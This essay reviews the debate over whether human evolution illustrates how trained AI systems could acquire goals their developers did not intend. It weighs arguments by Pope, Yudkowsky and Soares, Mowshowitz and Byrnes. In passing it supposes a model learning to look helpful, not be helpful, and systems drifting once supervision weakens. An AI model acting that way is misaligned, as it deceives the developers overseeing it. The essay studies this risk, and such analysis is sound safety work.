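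Evidence of this kind must also be able to reduce worry about alignment as well as increase it. Many people became more worried when Microsoft's Bing chatbot began behaving strangely under the name Sydney. If they were right to, they should become somewhat less worried when later assistants behave well.

### Have humans abandoned fitness?

Some critics deny that humans are a case of failed alignment. In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, Jacob Cannell points out that human intelligence has enormously increased the number of humans. He argues that if intelligent species often stopped reproducing, we would expect to find traces of them, such as the ruins of their cities. The absence of such traces is weak evidence, because human-level intelligence may simply be rare. But the growth of the human population is a real success by the standard of evolutionary fitness. People have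 also sometimes pursued something close to fitness on purpose, as when many noble families planned marriages to extend their bloodlines.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that people want children and families, not copies of their genes. In *A lot of people want kids*, in the supplement, they imagine a safe and beneficial treatment for children that would stop their parents' DNA from being passed on, and they predict that parents would be delighted with it.

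*The Evolution Argument Sucks*, a critique of the book, answers that selection favours heritable traits, whatever material carries them, and not DNA as a molecule. An animal that stored ten copies of its genome in every cell would make far more DNA, but selection wouldn't favour it unless more of its offspring survived. Parents who want descendants like themselves therefore want something fairly close to what selection favours.

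People still fall far short of maximising it. Byrnes notes that nobody bids their life savings for the chance to be a sperm donor. A commenter on the critique adds that people have many more children than chance would produce, but many fewer than they could. Whether this counts as alignment depends on the standard we choose, and few developers would be satisfied with an AI that followed their intentions only this closely.

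In Byrnes's thought experiment, a designer named Ev built humans to spread their genes. Suppose she returns to find that people have replaced DNA with a more durable molecule. She might be pleased or horrified, depending on whether she cared about DNA itself or heredity in general. Either goal would have led her to design the same humans 100,000 years ago, because the difference didn't matter then. A developer's intentions may be just as incomplete about technologies that don't exist yet.

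### Two training runs

Pope agrees that people don't pursue fitness, but he denies that they are an example of a trained system going wrong after deployment. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, he points out that each person's brain learns from scratch. So an ancestral brain on the savannah and a modern brain among supermarkets and pharmacies are two training runs with nearly the same starting design but different data.

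The machine-learning equivalent would be to train one network on photographs of animals and a new network with the same architecture on photographs of house numbers. The two would behave differently, but nobody would say that the first had failed to generalise. Pope considers the hypothesis that trained systems do exactly what their training rewards, which would be good news for developers who reward the right things. This hypothesis also predicts that modern people will behave differently from their ancestors, because modern life rewards different things. We would therefore expect people to use contraception even if training worked perfectly.

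The contraceptive pill is a partial counterexample. The adults who started taking it when it went on sale in 1960 had grown up without it, so they had learned in one environment and then encountered a new option, much like a deployed model. But they were mostly acting on values they already had, such as wanting a partner and a small family. Their behaviour departed from genetic fitness but not much from what they had learned to want during their lives, which fits Pope's view.

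He also argues that evolution had almost no chance of making people value fitness. No ancestral human had the concept, so none could value it more than others did, and selection can only act on traits that vary. In *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, Pope notes that evolution could not penalise a taste for ice cream before ice cream existed, whereas developers can penalise a model's unwanted behaviour during training if they notice it.

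Pope prefers to compare a model's training with a person's learning over a lifetime, because both processes directly change the system that does the thinking. Researchers can also study billions of people, but only one evolution of the human species. In an earlier essay, he gave about 60 per cent of the weight to human learning when predicting how an AI's goals relate to its training, 4 per cent to human evolution and 36 per cent to everything else. He later shifted much of the weight to results from machine learning.

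This comparison is more encouraging, though not entirely. Someone who grew up enjoying the company of dogs and was then given great power would be unlikely to wipe dogs out. But people don't simply want whatever their brains reward. Most would refuse to press a button that gave them the greatest possible pleasure and killed a member of their family. Pope counts this as a mismatch between reward and values. Such a mismatch protects us from some bad outcomes, but it also means a developer who chooses the right reward can still get a model with other goals.

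Byrnes largely accepts Pope's choice of comparison but still finds it worrying. Ev gave people hunger, and some of them now take drugs to suppress it. She gave them curiosity to make them explore their surroundings, but many explore video games instead. She didn't foresee the drugs or the games. A careful designer could have predicted some of this, but it is much easier to see in hindsight.

### What a known cause rules out

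Pope's most ambitious claim is that evolution shouldn't be used even as an illustration. He imagines a car company, EVO-Inc., whose cars sometimes explode because the insane space clowns who run it use landmines as hubcaps. Other carmakers can learn nothing from this about their own fuel tanks. If they tried, they might put armour between the driver and the wheels, which wouldn't stop a fuel fire.

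Mowshowitz disagrees in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence For the Sharp Left Turn*. He argues that if the company making the world's most functional cars used landmines as hubcaps, the landmines would explain why its cars exploded, but we would still want to know why nobody removed them. We would also learn something about whether companies notice obvious dangers.

He is also not much reassured by the idea of two training runs. If a system's goals depend on the details of its data and training, then each more capable system, trained on new data with new methods, may end up with different goals. Pope replies that goals could hardly come from anything other than data and training. Pope is right, but this only identifies what developers need to control and does not show that they can control it well enough.

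They also disagree about how strongly the human jump in ability supports the theory that optimization in general tends to cause sudden jumps. Suppose someone gives that theory a 20 per cent chance. If the human jump was certain under the theory and had only a 1 per cent chance otherwise, Bayes' rule raises the theory's probability to 96 per cent. Pope thinks the jump was almost certain either way, because culture was bound to preserve learning that had previously been lost. In that case, the probability stays at about 20 per cent. Someone who gives Pope's explanation a 50 per cent chance of being right, and otherwise keeps the 1 per cent figure, ends up at about 33 per cent.

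Mowshowitz asks us to imagine that civilisation had developed gradually over millions of years, and that people consciously pursued genetic fitness. That would surely have made us less worried about AI, so what actually happened must make us more worried. The logic is sound, but the effect may be tiny. Pope considers such a world nearly impossible. If it had a 1 per cent chance and would have refuted the theory completely, not seeing it would raise the probability of the theory from, say, 20 per cent to only 20.2 per cent. The size of the effect therefore depends on how much confidence Pope's explanation of the human jump deserves, and researchers still disagree about what caused that jump.

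### Evidence and illustration

Defenders of the comparison often say they use evolution as an illustration, not as direct evidence. They contrast this with the direct argument that because humans do not share evolution's "goal", AIs will not share their developers' goals. The illustration is only meant to help people notice features of training that could give a model unwanted goals. Once people have noticed those features, they can discuss AI without referring to evolution.

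*The Evolution Argument Sucks* accepts the weakest version of the argument, that a process can select for one thing and produce a creature that wants another. A single example is enough to show this, however much the process differs from gradient descent. In *The Standard Analogy*, a fictional dialogue, the pessimist admits that the two processes differ but considers the differences irrelevant to the lessons he draws. That is reasonable if the lesson is that misaligned goals are possible. To say that they are likely, he would need to show that the differences don't affect the odds.

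The critique also objects that some people present evolution as a guide to how training works, then call it a metaphor when someone challenges the details. An inaccurate metaphor can leave listeners believing that they understand AI when they don't. The critique also argues that direct evidence should replace broad comparisons once it exists. Knowing that most wars cause fewer than a million casualties helps when guessing the casualties in the next war, but it would be absurd to rely on that for a current war with casualty reports. Similarly, AI models now exist, so researchers can study them directly.

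This is a good argument about current models, but the book's warning concerns future systems with much greater abilities. Evidence from today's models is still likely to be more relevant to those systems than evidence from apes, but it does not show how they will behave.

We also can't infer from evolution which alignment methods will fail. Any method that works will have to use some difference between AI development and evolution, such as the ability to inspect a model or correct it during training. To evaluate a method, we should ask whether the difference it uses is big enough for it to work.

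People's views on the comparison do not determine their views on the danger from AI. Byrnes thinks evolution is a poor analogy for AI development, yet *More reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* reports that he agrees with about 90 per cent of the book and thinks several arguments independently support its conclusions. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Joe Carlsmith discusses the book's concern by asking whether AIs will resemble aliens. He shares some of the alarm but is more optimistic than Yudkowsky and Soares.

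### Abilities that create new situations

Pope attributes the rise of human abilities to culture, so he sees no reason to expect an AI to become much more general unless its training data expands to match. In his 2025 review of the debate, Byrnes replies that for knowledge to grow, people must not only pass on ideas but also judge which ones are good and keep building on them.

He imagines mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper. They come out knowing more mathematics, although they received no new data, because they can tell whether an argument makes sense. A chess program can also improve by itself, since the rules determine who won, and software can similarly check formal proofs. But no such checker exists for running a business or for moral philosophy, where people rely on their own judgement.

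Pope accepts part of this. He agrees that a model can generate many answers, keep the ones that score well and train on them, if it or another judge can recognise better answers. He expects the process to stall in most fields when the scores stop matching real quality. Byrnes thinks the ability to judge answers can also improve, as it does in mathematicians. In 2025 he believed that publicly available models did not yet combine all three abilities to any significant degree, but expected future ones to.

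If he is right, greater abilities could also create situations that goals weren't shaped for. People who keep learning invent things like contraception, which give them choices their ancestors never had. They can correct false beliefs about these inventions by experiment, but no experiment can show them that they have the wrong goal. This is why Soares and Yudkowsky expect abilities to generalise further than alignment.

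Pope and the AI researcher Beren Millidge expect the opposite, because judging an outcome is often easier than bringing it about. For example, almost everyone opposes engineered plagues, although few people know how to make one. An AI that has learned human preferences would therefore have guidance about things it cannot do yet. Pope also paired each of eight alignment techniques with each of eleven recent advances in AI abilities, and expected no catastrophic conflict in any of the 88 pairs. However, none of those advances, which included better optimizers and more efficient training, let a model keep learning and inventing by itself.

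Byrnes thinks much depends on supervision. Ev left humans alone for 100,000 years, but developers can watch their systems, ask what they are doing and correct them. This protection weakens if people let AI systems work for long periods on problems that nobody else understands.

### Does more feedback give better goals?

A genome has little room to describe an abstract goal. Hubinger and colleagues point out that early humans could not have learned about DNA from their senses, so a brain that valued genetic fitness would have needed an inborn model of DNA and of how behaviour affects it. An inborn liking for sweet food requires much less genetic information, because the tongue already detects sugar. Sparse feedback and a small genome may therefore have led evolution to produce brains that value crude substitutes for fitness.

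Language models have less of this problem because their training text contains many descriptions of what people want. Even the single bit from a reinforcement-learning attempt can be enough to choose between two concepts the model already has.

But that bit has to come from a situation where the two concepts lead to different behaviour. Suppose a model could learn either to be helpful or to look helpful. If every training example rewards both equally, neither more examples of the same kind nor more detailed scores will separate them. Selection and gradient descent share this limitation because both respond only to what happens in the situations they sample.

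The number and variety of situations can therefore matter more than the number of bits from each. If a revealing situation comes up with probability q, the chance that it never appears in n independent examples is

(1 − q)ⁿ

If a situation has a one-in-a-million chance of appearing in each training example, the chance that training never includes it is 99 per cent after 10,000 examples and about 0.005 per cent after 10 million. If the situation depends on a technology that does not exist yet, no amount of ordinary training will include it. Developers can invent artificial examples, which natural selection cannot do, but they have to think of the situation first.

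When two models score equally well, the training method can affect which one it finds, so bandwidth could influence a model's goals. *A Lens on the Sharp Left Turn* uses "slack" to mean how far a learning process can go before something corrects it. Humans had a lot of slack because their brains learned for a lifetime, while selection responded only to how many children they had. A model that reasons at length before receiving one score may also have a lot. The essay suggests training one agent with frequent feedback and another with sparse feedback, then comparing how well their alignment carries over to a new situation, but it does not report such a test.

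A commenter doubts that the result would settle the debate. Optimists like Pope might change their minds if training turned out to have a lot of slack, but finding only a little slack would not reassure pessimists like Yudkowsky, because they also doubt that people would use the extra control well.

The simulated runners that Shuvaev and colleagues trained provide some indirect evidence, which does not favour high bandwidth, because a small genome seems to have ruled out strange solutions such as tumbling. But the experiment restricted the size of the genome, not the frequency of feedback, and it measured how well the runners moved, which is weak evidence about the goals a more capable system would have.
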